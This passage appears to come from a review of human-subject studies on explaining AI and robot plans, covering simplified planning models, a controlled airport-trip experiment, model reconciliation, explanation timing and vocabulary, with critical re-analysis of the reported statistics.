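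When van Opheusden and colleagues limited players to 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move, those with more time looked further ahead but played no better. The fitted program suggests that they also overlooked more patterns at the longest limit, which cancelled out the benefit. People can spend longer and still miss something, so a theory that measures effort as the time a person takes to establish a conclusion would be better if it also included the chance of an oversight. Franco and colleagues found that the number of conditions had no significant effect on accuracy in their switch task, so a shorter model may not reduce that chance, even though it gives people fewer things to overlook.

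Someone who asks an agent about its plan will often be new to the agent's model, so beginners may be a better guide than practised players. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, tested more than 1,000 people on 121 board games, almost all of them new to the players. Their program for imitating beginners looks only one move ahead. They had 302 people play 40 of the new games, plus noughts and crosses, each for a single round. In 37 of these 41 games, the program explained people's moves better than either a random player or a program that looked about five moves ahead. The program that looked further ahead did comparatively better late in a game, when there were fewer moves to consider.

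Another 238 people read the rules and predicted how each game would turn out without playing it. Averaging the results of about six simulated games played by the one-move program matched their predictions best, accounting for 81% of the variation, compared with 65% for the deeper program. People's predictions were also reasonable. In the 78 games whose correct outcome Collins and colleagues could calculate, the correct outcome accounted for 62% of the variation in people's answers.

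Imagining a few games can be enough to judge who is likely to win, but not to confirm an explanatory criterion, because the criterion covers every policy. If beginners judge plans as they judge games, a single example run should be easy to take in, but they may also treat it as stronger evidence than it is. Solver time would then measure an exhaustive search that beginners never attempt. An alternative measure would be how often a program reaches the right answer after simulating a few shallow runs of the simplified model. The games all involved placing pieces on a grid, which is a familiar format, so people may manage even less with an unfamiliar planning model.

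### Where people stop looking

Two plans can have the same number of facts and steps but differ in how likely people are to think them through to the end. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), 46 volunteers moved between six boxes, with two choices at each box, and every move won or lost money. They had to plan two to eight moves ahead, and eight moves give 256 possible sequences. A few moves carried a large loss of 140, 100 or 70, depending on the group. The largest win was always 140.

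In the group with losses of 70, it was often best to accept the loss, because a win of 140 came after it. People did this in short sequences but often missed the opportunity when it came later in a longer one. Huys and colleagues fitted several models to the choices to find out why. A model that examined every sequence in full matched 77% of choices. In the best model, which matched 91%, people could stop evaluating a sequence when they reached a large loss, and could be drawn to boxes that had paid well before. Of the 46 participants, 40 were more likely to stop evaluating after a large loss than after other moves.

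Participants stopped early about as much when it cost them money as when it didn't. In the group with losses of 140, stopping was harmless because there was always an equally good sequence without the large loss. In the other two groups, it cost them money. People's dislike of losing does not fully explain this behavior. Participants gave losses about 1.4 times the weight of equal wins, but the data still pointed to stopping early after Huys and colleagues allowed for this.

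The coffee robot's plan begins with an empty-handed trip to the study door, which is something like a loss. A person who stops thinking there won't reach the later step where the open door helps. A wasted minute may not put people off as losing money does, so this is only a possibility. But it suggests that a measure of effort should consider where the losses come in a plan as well as how many steps there are.

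Early stopping would also make response times misleading, because a person who abandons a line of thought can answer quickly. If a foil starts with a high-cost step, the user may dismiss it at once and agree with the agent without checking anything. A witness that covers the whole run might help, since it continues past the point where the user would have stopped.

### How people explain why one plan is worse

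While these experiments show how people think for themselves, Krarup and colleagues (2026) studied what people tell others. They recruited 20 people online, including engineers, a carer and a therapist. Each person saw four planning tasks, described in words and pictures, along with the best plan for each. The tasks were delivering food by truck, taking pictures with a satellite, building houses, and collecting samples with a rover. The researchers then added two restrictions to each task in turn, such as having to use a different truck, and asked participants to explain why the plan had become worse or the task impossible. This gave 160 explanations of 7 to 88 words.

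Two coders picked out the reasons in each explanation. Krarup and colleagues then tested each reason by removing the corresponding detail from a formal model of the task, as in equal-cost abstraction. They matched 151 of the explanations (94%) to at least one such abstraction. They classed 123 explanations as causal, meaning that they explained why the plans differed, and 37 as descriptive, meaning that they only described how. For example, "It uses two instruments, so there are more steps" would be descriptive.

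The explanations contained 265 reasons. Removing the detail closed the gap completely for 159 of them (60%) and partly for 58. The other 48 were irrelevant, since removing them made no difference. Most of the reasons were conditions on actions (114) or how long actions take (101).

Krarup and colleagues predicted that people would give a single reason, but only 71 of the 151 explanations did. Another 43 gave two, and 37 gave three or more. The paper still recommends that automatic explanations be minimal, which may be good advice but doesn't follow from what these participants wrote.

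More than half of the irrelevant reasons (27 of 48) came from one question about the satellite. It has two instruments, and the first can take only infrared images. The original plan takes every picture with the second. The participants had to explain why it takes longer to use the first instrument for one of the infrared images. The second instrument is still needed for a visible-light image, so the satellite has to use both. These were the most common reasons:

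| Reason given | Times given | Does removing it close the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| It takes time to turn on the extra instrument | 9 | No |
| It takes time to calibrate it | 7 | No |
| The first instrument can't take visible-light images | 7 | Yes |
| It takes time to turn an instrument off | 5 | No |
| Both instruments have to be calibrated | 4 | Yes, but it also changes the original plan's cost |
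| Only one instrument can be on at a time | 4 | No |

The satellite can turn its instruments on and off and calibrate them while it is doing something else, so these steps don't necessarily add time, though they sound as if they should. The participants had the information they needed in the task description and both plans, but they seem to have added up the extra steps without working out which ones overlapped. This is a small example of an inferential gap, and it shows that a reason that comes naturally to people can be wrong. A system that learned to explain plans by copying people would copy this mistake too.

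A causal explanation need not be correct. One of the paper's examples correctly states that the first instrument can take only one type of image, but wrongly attributes the extra time to calibration.

In the delivery task, the scoring may have been too strict. One question asked why the task is impossible with a large truck that has no refrigerator, when a small truck without one can do it. The most common reason, given 16 times, was that the large truck is too heavy for the bridge. Krarup and colleagues counted this as only a partial explanation, because without the weight limit the large truck could make the delivery but would still be slower than the refrigerated truck in the original plan. But the weight limit is exactly what separates the large truck from the small one, so it answers the question that participants read.

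The statistical tests are weaker than they look because Krarup and colleagues assumed that 50% of answers would match by chance. Almost any explanation that mentions a fact from the task will match an abstraction, since a researcher can delete that fact from the model. A figure of 94% is therefore unsurprising and doesn't show that people mentally removed anything. Only 0.4% of the text drew on how the plans would look with the detail removed.

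The tests also treat the answers as independent, although each person wrote eight of them. If reasons from the same person had even a weak correlation of 0.2, the 265 reasons would carry only as much information as about 77 independent ones, and 60% would no longer differ significantly from 50% at the 1% level that Krarup and colleagues used. The finding that most explanations were causal would still hold after this correction.

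Some of the counts are also inconsistent. Krarup and colleagues write that 127 of the 159 complete reasons left the cost of the original plan unchanged, but the entries in their full list add up to 144. The 144 include "longer travel time" in the delivery task, although the truck in the original plan also has to drive. People probably prefer reasons that leave the original plan's cost unchanged, but it is unclear how strongly. Krarup and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and leave firmer tests to later work.

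The larger limitation is that nobody had to use the explanations. People may write what comes to mind most easily or what sounds thorough, and the study can't show whether their explanations would have helped a reader understand the plan.

### What helped people find their way

In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026) gave people's explanations to others to use. They preregistered the main predictions for their four experiments, which used 24 grid maps with a hidden treasure. First, 50 people who could see a whole map wrote 1,200 messages, averaging 21 words, to help a partner who could see only the nearby squares.

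To rank the messages, Zhou and colleagues had a language model turn each one into guidance for a simulated traveller. The guidance covered which moves to prefer and which places to head for. The traveller tried the map several times, and asked for a new reading of the message whenever it got stuck. The message's score was

−*α* × (average number of readings) − *β* × (length of the shortest successful route) + *γ* × (share of attempts that succeeded),

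where *α*, *β* and *γ* are weights. Zhou and colleagues then picked a good, a medium and a bad message for each map.

A second group of 50 people saw the maps and rated the good messages most helpful, followed by the medium ones and then the bad ones. The ranking also held for people who had to find the treasure. The 150 people who received a message took about 8 fewer steps on average than 50 people who had none, and each improvement in quality, from bad to medium or medium to good, saved 3 to 4 more steps.

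Once Zhou and colleagues took the score into account, a message's length had almost no relation to how helpful people rated it. People seemed to most dislike messages that would need repeated reinterpretation or might not lead to the treasure at all.

Instructions about what to do made a large difference. People took about 25 steps when the message included them and 34 when it didn't. Messages that only described where the treasure was, such as "top-left corner", received an average rating of 25, compared with 62 for instructions alone and 64 for both together. The difference between the last two could easily be chance, but it grew on harder maps, where ratings for instructions alone fell and ratings for the combination held up. This is probably because a landmark helps people recover after a wrong turn, while a list of moves stops being useful after the first mistake. However, the evidence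 for combining them comes from ratings by people who didn't have to find their way.

The simulated traveller was a good stand-in for people overall, but it failed systematically. Zhou and colleagues found 15 messages that people rated highly but the simulated traveller usually couldn't follow, and 19 that worked for it but people rated lower. The first group averaged 35 words and often counted out the steps, while the second averaged 17 words and relied on landmarks. A system that used the simulated traveller to choose explanations would therefore tend to reject some long, explicit messages that people like. It is less clear that people would do better with those messages, because this comparison also used ratings.

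Giving directions is easier than explaining a choice, because the partner in this study needed only a route that worked, not a reason to think no other route was better.

The way people distributed detail may still be useful for explaining plans. Their messages were no longer when the treasure was further away, but they were much longer on maps with many corridors and dead ends (a correlation of 0.73). People wrote less on open maps, where a wrong turn is easy to correct, so they seem to have added detail where a mistake would be harder to undo. The search for a minimal explanatory model doesn't do this, so it can remove details that would matter to someone who acts on the explanation, such as a colleague who sets off for the lift without a key to the security door.

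## Controlled experiment: the trip to the airport

Sreedharan and colleagues also tested their simplified models on 180 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They split the participants into six groups of 30 and gave each group a different explanation of the same travel plan. One group got all four simplifications, four groups got all but one, and the last got the full model.

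### The trip and the six explanations

A traveller has to get from home to an airport and board a flight. The full model has 12 facts and these 11 actions:

| Action | Minutes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the city station | 15 | Certain |
| Take a taxi to the downtown station | 15 | Certain, but uses up a cash voucher |
| Catch a train at the city station | 25 | Express 1/2, regular 1/4, neither 1/4 |
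| Ride the express train | 50 | Reaches the downtown station 1/2 of the time |
| Ride the regular train | 85 | Reaches the downtown station 1/4 of the time |
| Take the shuttle from the downtown station to the terminal | 15 | Certain, but uses up a cash voucher |
| Check in | 15 | Certain |
| Check in luggage | 15 | Certain |
| Wait for the gate to be confirmed | 15 | Confirmed 1/2 of the time |
| Go through security | 5 | Certain |
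| Board | 5 | Certain |

Suppose the traveller starts at home with one voucher. The taxi is quick, but it uses up the voucher and leaves the traveller downtown with no way to pay for the shuttle. The train is slower but saves the voucher for the shuttle. Even if nothing goes wrong, it takes 105 minutes to walk to the station, catch the express, ride it and take the shuttle, and that only gets the traveller to the terminal.

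Participants read a dialogue in which a system estimates how long the trip will take and a user asks why it can't be done in an hour. The answer was a description of the model and one run of the plan as a witness. A program wrote the descriptions from a template, listing each action's preconditions, the facts it would make true or false, and its duration in minutes.

The fully simplified version kept six facts, left out chance, ended the trip at the terminal instead of the plane, and dropped the actions that don't help the traveller get there. Sreedharan and colleagues found it with an exhaustive search that used solvers as a stand-in for human effort. A smaller model would also answer the question. For a bound of one hour, three facts are enough: whether the traveller has a voucher, is at the downtown station, and is at the terminal. The quickest trip in that model takes 65 minutes, by express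 and then shuttle. The search may have used a stricter bound, or such small models may have been equally easy for the solvers. The three-fact model might not be easier for people anyway, because the traveller in it rides a train without boarding one.

Participants had 15 minutes to complete the quiz and were paid $3.30. The two fastest people in a group who got everything right earned a $5 bonus. One question checked whether participants had read the instructions. The main question asked how to speed up the trip and offered five options, two of them correct. Participants had to understand the plan in the dialogue to identify one correct option and reason about a different starting situation to identify the other.

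In the results below, "retained" means a person finished in time and passed the check on the instructions. "Correct" means they picked at least one of the two right options. Times are averages for the people who were correct, with 95% confidence intervals. Each *p*-value compares a group's times with those of the fully simplified group.

| Simplification left out | Characters of text | Retained (of 30) | Correct | Satisfied | Time (seconds) | *p* |
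|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully simplified) | 1,493 | 27 | 22 | 85% | 238 ± 26 | – |
| Determinization | 1,805 | 27 | 23 | 81% | 281 ± 48 | 0.096 |
| Local approximation | 2,274 | 27 | 24 | 81% | 370 ± 66 | 0.0022 |
| Decomposition | 2,429 | 24 | 17 | 67% | 249 ± 40 | 0.343 |
| State abstraction | 3,211 | 24 | 20 | 67% | 300 ± 46 | 0.029 |
| All four (full model) | 4,596 | 21 | 18 | 90% | 394 ± 71 | 0.00042 |

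### What each simplification contributed

People who read the full model took about two and a half minutes longer than people who read the fully simplified one. This difference is the study's main result and is unlikely to be due to chance. A test across all six groups also found that their times differed (*p* = 0.0027).

Leaving out local approximation had the largest effect of any single change. The sample run still stopped at the terminal, but the description included later actions, such as boarding. People took 132 seconds longer with this version, though 24 of the 27 participants retained gave a right answer, the best result of any group. They seem to have worked through the irrelevant actions without being misled by them.

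The group without decomposition read the same description, and their sample run continued until the traveller boarded the flight. They were quick, at 249 seconds, but only 17 of 24 got a right answer. Sreedharan and colleagues think that reasoning over a longer stretch of the trip led people to wrong conclusions. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. In the fully simplified group, 22 of 27 were right, and a difference this large would arise by chance about half the time (*p* ≈ 0.5 on Fisher's exact test). In the group without local approximation, 24 of 27 were right, and *p* for that comparison is about 0.16.

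This comparison also changes two things at once. Once the goal is to board the flight, the actions inside the terminal become relevant, so local approximation can't remove them. The group without decomposition therefore lost much of the benefit of local approximation too. It is fairer to compare that group with the group without local approximation, because the two groups' descriptions were identical.

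Determinization changed the length of the text the least, and its effect on time was inconclusive. In the group that read about chance but got the other three simplifications, 88% said they understood probabilities. The result might differ for people who find probabilities hard.

Leaving out state abstraction added 62 seconds (*p* = 0.029). That passes the usual 5% threshold for a single comparison, but there were five comparisons with the fully simplified group. The simplest correction divides the threshold by five, to 1%. At that level, only the full model and the version without local approximation still differ clearly from the fully simplified one. The published *p*-values don't quite match the published intervals (for decomposition, the intervals imply about 0.6 rather than 0.343), but recalculating them leaves the same two comparisons below 1%.

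The stratified search supposedly takes its order from a user study, but it begins with state abstraction and tries local approximation last. If the order should reflect what saves people the most time, these results suggest that local approximation should come first.

People must have saved some of the time because they had less to read. At 240 words a minute, and six characters a word including the space, a person reads 24 characters a second. The table compares the extra reading time expected at this speed with the extra time people took, both relative to the fully simplified group.

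| Simplification left out | Extra characters | Expected extra reading time (seconds) | Actual extra time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinization | 312 | 13 | 44 |
| Local approximation | 781 | 33 | 132 |
| Decomposition | 936 | 39 | 11 |
| State abstraction | 1,718 | 72 | 62 |
| All four | 3,103 | 129 | 156 |

By this rough estimate, reading time accounts for the whole effect of state abstraction and most of the effect of the full set. A shorter text still benefits the reader. But the theory is about the effort of establishing a conclusion, and a good summary of the full model might have saved as much reading time without changing the model. The study had no group that read such a summary.

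Local approximation is the exception. Without it, people took about 100 seconds longer than the extra reading would explain. This may be because the description covered actions that never appeared in the sample run, and people spent time working out whether those actions mattered. In the group without decomposition, the run included the later part of the trip, so it was obvious where the same actions fit.

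Sreedharan and colleagues also conclude that length doesn't determine how long people take. Their example is that people were faster without state abstraction than without local approximation, although they had 937 more characters to read. Based on the published intervals, the *p*-value for that difference is about 0.09, so it could be chance. A better example is the two groups with identical descriptions, where people given the slightly longer text finished two minutes sooner (*p* ≈ 0.006). *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) makes the more general point that length is an imperfect guide to simplicity, because a longer message can be easier to understand than a short, obscure one.

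### The people missing from the averages

The study lost 30 of its 180 participants, and groups with longer texts tended to lose more: 3, 3, 3, 6, 6 and 9 people, from the shortest text to the longest. A standard test for a trend gives a *p*-value of about 0.01, so the explanations probably caused some of the losses. People with more to read may have run out of time, or skimmed and then failed the check on the instructions. The paper doesn't break down the losses by reason.

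This makes the remaining groups harder to compare. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment*, warn that researchers often distort the effect they measure by dropping people based on something that happened after the experiment began to influence them. If the people who found the full model hardest dropped out, the 21 who stayed with it may have been more able or more patient than the 27 who stayed with the simplified one.

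The accuracy result depends on whether the people who were not retained are counted. Sreedharan and colleagues describe the fall in correct answers, from 22 with the simplified model to 18 with the full one, as drastic. But among the people retained, accuracy was slightly higher with the full model, at 86% against 81%. Among all 30 people recruited to each group, it was higher with the simplified model, at 73% against 60%. Counting only the people retained makes sense if the others were careless and would have failed whatever they read. If they failed because of the text, everyone recruited should be counted. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance, and for the larger one *p* is about 0.4.

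Groups of 30 are too small to settle this. From a baseline of 73% correct, a study of this size would reliably detect only a fall of about 34 percentage points or more. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), another online study of explanations from a planner, had groups of 65 and 66 people, enough to detect a fall of about 23 points or more. It also excluded people afterwards if they had not reached the end or had never used the explanation interface.

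The times also leave out everyone who gave a wrong answer. The average for the full model covers 18 of the 30 people recruited, and the average without decomposition covers only 17. It seems unlikely that the group without decomposition looks fast only because its slower members answered wrongly. The seven people with wrong answers would have had to take about 11 minutes each, out of the 15 allowed, to bring the group's average up to the 370 seconds of the group without local approximation.

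The main result probably understates the benefit because it leaves out people who ran out of time. They had used the full 15 minutes, and presumably more of them had the longest text than any other. The finding that people were faster with the simplified model is therefore fairly secure, but the study does not establish whether they were also more accurate.

The study could easily check people's attention before showing them the explanation, so that the version they read couldn't affect whether they failed. It could also report how many of the people recruited had found a right answer by each minute, which would keep everyone in the comparison, including those who never finished.

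### Satisfaction

Readers given the full model were the most likely to be satisfied, at 90%, but they were also the slowest. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the amount of detail may have impressed people even as it slowed them down or misled them. They take the result as further evidence that satisfaction is a poor measure of whether an explanation works.

In the full-model group, 19 of 21 people were satisfied, compared with 23 of 27 in the fully simplified group. If one fewer person in the full-model group had been satisfied, the shares would have been 86% and 85%. Dropouts also affect the comparison, since people who gave up on the full model were probably less satisfied than those who stayed. Counting everyone recruited, 63% of the full-model group are known to have been satisfied, compared with 77% of the fully simplified group.

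The idea that longer text impresses people doesn't fit the other groups well either. The version without state abstraction had the second-longest text, but only 16 of its 24 readers were satisfied, which tied for the lowest share.

The results do support a weaker claim. Among the people retained, those who read the full model took much longer than those who read the simplified one but were about as satisfied. A designer who had asked only about satisfaction would have missed the difference in time.

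### What the quiz measured

The explanatory criterion was that no version of the trip takes less than an hour. In the quiz, participants had to say how to make the trip faster, not confirm that criterion. This is a question about what is possible, and a sound simplification doesn't guarantee correct answers to such questions. The recorded times therefore measure Comp only indirectly.

The scoring was also generous. A person who picked one of the five options at random had a 40% chance of being right. The phrase "at least one correct answer" suggests that people could pick more than one. If so, two random picks would include a right option 70% of the time, which is about how well the group without decomposition did. Separate results for the two right options would also have been useful, because the one about a different starting situation came closest to testing whether people could apply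 the model to something new.

The bonus may also have affected the results. It was larger than the basic payment and went to the fastest people, so participants had a reason to stop checking as soon as an answer looked right. Someone deciding whether to approve an agent's plan might read more slowly and gain more from the detail. All 180 participants also read about the same trip and the same question, so the study can't show how far each simplification's benefits would carry over to other tasks.

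No participant had to answer a question that the simplified model wasn't built for, such as when to leave home. In the simplified model, which leaves out chance, the trip to the terminal takes 105 minutes. In the full model, the traveller misses both trains on one trip in four and can't continue. The trips that reach the terminal take 235 minutes on average, because the traveller often has to repeat a train ride. Someone who allowed 105 minutes would arrive on time on only one trip in four.

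## Controlled experiments with planners: how much detail people need

The airport study compared six versions of one text about one trip. Other experiments have compared longer and shorter explanations of plans on different tasks. Most also changed the wording, timing or format, so when a shorter explanation did better, its length may not have been the reason.

| What people did | People in the results | What differed between explanations | What the researchers measured |
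|---|---|---|---|
| Judged a rescue robot's route | 27 | Amount of detail | Correct judgements |
| Solved a box-pushing puzzle | 28 | Amount of detail | Time, workload |
| Read why a robot had sent some data | 120 | Amount of detail and wording | Opinions of the explanation |
| Supervised a Mars rover | 94 | Timing, and amount in some groups | Correct judgements, workload |
| Followed a robot out of a damaged building | 54 | Amount, grouping and timing | Correct judgements, workload |
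| Questioned a warehouse plan | 20 | Format | Satisfaction |

The rescue experiment was the only one in which people had to judge whether a plan was the best available, the kind of conclusion an explanatory criterion supports. In the rover and building experiments, people had to tell sensible actions from random ones.

### Judging a rescue robot's route

As far as Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues knew, nobody had tried model reconciliation on people before their 2018 empirical follow-up to *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They used a mock search-and-rescue mission. A robot inside a damaged building has an up-to-date map, while its commander outside has an old one that doesn't show where rubble has fallen. The robot can correct the commander's map in three ways:

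- A full explanation lists every difference between the two maps.
- A plan explanation lists only the differences that affect actions in the robot's plan. It shows that the plan works, but not always that it is the best one.
- A minimal explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan the best one on the commander's map.

In the first of two studies by Chakraborti and colleagues, participants played the robot and marked corrections on a teammate's map for 12 plans. Twelve participants had to show that each plan worked and was the best one, and they mostly listed every difference. Another 10 had the same task but also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave minimal explanations.

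Chakraborti and colleagues conclude that people prefer minimal explanations when communication is limited. But the researchers had told the second group to be brief, so the result shows only that people could find the smallest set of corrections when asked. Without that instruction, people gave more detail, perhaps because the maps had few differences and nobody was short of time.

Both groups were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were enough. Many participants added notes in their own words, and some compared the plan's cost with the cost of routes the teammate might have expected, a comparison that model reconciliation leaves to the listener.

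In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw the robot's route on the old map and had to say whether it was the best route or just a workable one. They could also pass or ask for an explanation, which was usually picked at random from the three types. They earned 50 points for a right answer, and lost 20 for a wrong answer and 5 for an explanation.

People who asked for an explanation mostly answered correctly, whichever type they got. This doesn't establish that a short explanation works as well as a long one, because Chakraborti and colleagues report no test of the difference, and people could answer correctly without checking the explanation. After a full or minimal explanation, the right answer was always that the route was the best, so anyone who trusted the robot would have been right. The plan explanations are better evidence that people checked, because on five maps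 they couldn't show that the route was the best, and people generally noticed.

The number of judgements behind these results is also unclear. Twenty-seven people with 12 maps each would have produced 324 cases, but the paper reports 382 in which the robot's plan needed explaining.

People asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was already the best one on the commander's own map and there was nothing to correct. This is the most relevant result for the inferential gap. Chakraborti and colleagues put it down partly to caution, which the scoring encouraged, and partly to people being imperfect planners. Caution could account for a lot of it. A right answer scored 70 points more than a wrong one, so giving up 5 points for an explanation made sense if it raised the chance of being right by just over 7 percentage points. Still, some of these people presumably had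 an accurate enough map but couldn't tell that the route was the best, and the empty explanation they got doesn't help with that.

The robot can also avoid explaining itself by taking a route that the commander expects. These routes had an average cost of 16. The robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 but needed an average of 2.5 corrections, while compromise routes that needed one correction had an average cost of 8.5. The averages cover different maps, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that explaining a single well-chosen detail can let a robot take a route with a much lower cost.

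### Fewer facts in a puzzle

The user study in the 2021 paper on personalised explanations by Sreedharan and colleagues varied little besides the amount of detail. Twenty-eight students played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before they could push a box. They knew which actions were available but not what each one required or did, and they had five minutes to finish.

Whenever a player tried an impossible move, the game showed an explanation of why it failed. The explanation gave the current situation, the conditions for the move, the condition that wasn't met, and the rules for the relevant actions. It included every fact in the model for 14 players, and only one unmet condition and whatever concerned it for the other 14. If a player in the second group failed again, the game kept the earlier fact and added another.

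The players with less detail finished in 164 seconds on average, compared with 201 for the others. They also reported a lower workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate six kinds of demand on a 20-point scale and then say which mattered most. The overall score is the average of the ratings, weighted by those answers. The table shows how much each kind of demand contributed to the total.

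| Part of the workload score | Full detail | Less detail |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2.90 | 1.41 |
| Frustration | 2.50 | 2.19 |
| Time pressure | 1.93 | 1.72 |
| Effort | 1.60 | 1.25 |
| Own performance (higher is worse) | 1.19 | 1.71 |
| Physical demand | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Total | 10.15 | 8.43 |

Mental demand accounts for most of the difference, as one would expect if extra facts make people think harder. Each figure combines a rating with a weight, though, so the players with less detail may have found the game less mentally demanding or may just have given mental demand less weight. Performance added more to these players' workload than to the other group's, even though the players with less detail were faster.

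Sreedharan and colleagues describe the difference in mental demand as significant, but they report no statistical tests or standard deviations. With 14 people in each group, the 37-second difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the standard deviation was below about 48 seconds, which is possible in a five-minute game but far from certain. For the total workload score, the standard deviation would have to be below about 2.2 points, so people's scores would have to be quite similar.

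Reading time could also explain the result, as it could for state abstraction in the airport study. At the reading speed used for that study, a person can read about 900 characters in 37 seconds. A player who read the whole model after two or three failed moves could easily have spent that long.

The study tested abstraction but not the personalised search described in the rest of the paper. To avoid delays, the game picked one of the unmet conditions at random instead of searching for the simplest model that would explain the failure. The search might have helped players more, since it could have left out details that the random choice included.

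### Words the person knows

People can also struggle with an explanation because they don't know its terms. Vasileiou and Yeoh recruited 120 people through Prolific to test their method of removing unfamiliar words. Participants told a robot to move to a square on a 5-by-4 grid. The robot went there but also sent some data to their station, and they asked it why.

To control which words people knew, Vasileiou and Yeoh replaced some terms in the explanation with random Greek letters. They then told participants what one, two or three of the letters meant. For each of these vocabularies, 20 people read a personalised explanation that used only words they knew, and 20 read the default explanation. Everyone rated seven statements on a five-point scale, such as "I am satisfied with the robot's explanation about how it behaved." These are the averages across all seven:

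| Letters with a known meaning | Personalised | Default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.87 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| Two | 4.16 | 2.65 | 1.51 |
| Three | 3.48 | 2.79 | 0.69 |

The personalised explanation scored significantly higher on all seven statements when participants knew one or two letters, but on only three statements when they knew three letters. Vasileiou and Yeoh suggest that personalisation may help less as people's vocabulary grows.

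The gap narrowed mostly because people liked the personalised explanation less. Its average fell by 0.68 between two known letters and three. The default explanation may be easier to read when people know more of the letters, but its average rose by only 0.14. The personalised explanation may have contained more detail, because the method never removes a word the person knows. With 20 people in a group, some of the drop could also be chance.

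Few people would give a high rating to an explanation full of undefined symbols, so the study is better evidence about vocabulary than about length. It also measured only how well people thought they understood. One of the largest differences was in how confident people with one known letter felt about explaining the robot's behaviour to someone else (3.95 against 2.10), but the study did not require anyone to explain it.

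### The right detail at the right time

A robot can also spread its explanation over the course of the plan, so that a person has less to take in at once. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues tried this in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (2019), with a simulated Mars rover that collects samples and takes pictures. They didn't tell participants that the rover has limited storage and memory, or that it has to calibrate its camera on a target before photographing it, and several of its actions look strange without those facts.

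Participants watched 30 actions and said which ones were questionable. Two of the actions were random, to give people a reason to stay alert, and three spatial puzzles gave them something else to think about. The explanation came in five versions. One gave every correction at the start, and another split the same corrections into random pieces and spread them evenly over the plan. The other three gave a correction only when the person would otherwise have expected the rover to do something different. These three differed in what had to make sense to the person at each point: all the actions so far, only the next action, or all the actions so far as part of any equally good plan.

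| When the corrections came | Corrections in total | Average per message | Actions people questioned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 5 | 5 | 7.3 | 80.4% |
| In random pieces | 5 | 1 | 8.8 | 74.6% |
| When needed: the plan so far | 6 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 85.8% |
| When needed: the next action | 5 | 1.25 | 5.3 | 85.2% |
| When needed: any equally good plan | 3 | 1 | 4.9 | 87.2% |

The three versions that gave corrections when needed did significantly better than the other two on both measures (*p* < 0.001). People also reported lower overall workload with those three on the NASA questionnaire (*p* = 0.0068).

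Timing explains these results better than message size does. A fact about the camera is useful just before the rover calibrates it, but people who get it at a random moment have one more thing to remember. Zakershahrak and colleagues suggest that the size of each message mattered most, because the three best versions had messages of similar size and got similar results. But the random pieces were just as small, and people did worse with them than with one long message (*p* = 0.043 for accuracy).

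The total amount of detail seems to have mattered less than when people received it. Among the three versions with five corrections each, people did best with the one that gave corrections as they were needed. The three versions that gave corrections when needed did not differ significantly from one another, although one used twice as many corrections as another. With only 18 to 20 people in each group, a modest effect of amount could have gone undetected.

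Zakershahrak and colleagues take the smaller number of questioned actions as a sign that people trusted the robot more. It is less clear whether that trust was deserved. If accuracy is the share of the 30 actions that a person judged correctly, the published figures imply how many mistakes of each kind people made. People who heard everything at the start wrongly questioned about 5.6 sensible actions and missed 0.3 of the two random ones. In the groups that got corrections when needed, people wrongly questioned 3.4 to 3.9 sensible actions and missed about 0.5 of the random ones. These groups questioned fewer sensible actions, but there is no sign that they were better at catching the robot's real mistakes.

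The study can't settle that point because Zakershahrak and colleagues dropped 56 of their 150 recruits for failing to identify the two random actions. The calculation above suggests that people who found only one stayed in, but anyone who missed both was probably excluded. Each group lost 10 to 12 people, so the losses were at least more even than in the airport study.

### Starting with the general cause

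Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020), in *Are We On The Same Page?*, grouped details under a common cause. Participants played someone trapped in an office building after an earthquake, with a robot to guide them out. The researchers sorted ten possible changes to the building under five general causes. For instance, a power cut stops the lift and makes a PIN pad lock one of the doors. The robot starts with the general cause and adds details only until the person can see why it isn't acting as they expected.

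After each explanation, participants chose the next action in the plan, wrote down what they thought the robot intended, and said whether it was behaving as they expected. The researchers compared this method with the staged explanations from the rover study and with a method from *Order Matters* (2020), which gives all the details in an order that makes each one easier to follow.

| Explanation | Average number of items | Actions people questioned (3 of 36 were questionable) | Accuracy |
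|---|---|---|---|
| General causes first | 4.3 | 3.2 | 94.4% |
| In stages | 9.3 | 4.7 | 86.6% |
| In a helpful order | 9.0 | 7.2 | 77.5% |

Mental demand and time pressure were also lowest when the robot started with general causes. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama conclude that grouping the details made most of the difference. They may be right, but the three methods also differ in how much information people get and when, so the experiment can't separate the effect of grouping from the effects of amount and timing.

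Counting items may make the first method look simpler than it is. "The power is out" counts as one item, but the listener still has to work out what follows from it. Most people can infer that the lift has stopped, but someone who doesn't know that the PIN pad locks the door in a power cut would need to be told. Grouping saves effort when people already know how the cause leads to its effects, but otherwise leaves them with more reasoning to do.

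The accuracy figures are hard to interpret. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama describe the 94.4% as their method matching 51 of 54 human responses, but 54 is also the number of responses they kept for the whole study. The figure could be a score for the participants or for the method's predictions about them, and they don't report how many people used each type of explanation. They also discarded responses from people who took more than four minutes. Those may well have been the people who found the explanations hardest, so leaving them out could hide some of the workload the study was meant to measure.

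### Letting people ask

In the experiments so far, the system mostly decided how much to tell people, but Krarup and colleagues let people decide for themselves in the second user study of their 2021 paper. The researchers asked 20 volunteers to imagine working in a warehouse and to question its plan until they were satisfied or no longer found the system useful. After each question, the system showed the original plan next to a new one that did what the user had suggested. For ten people, it also highlighted the differences between the plans and their costs, while the other ten had to find the differences themselves.

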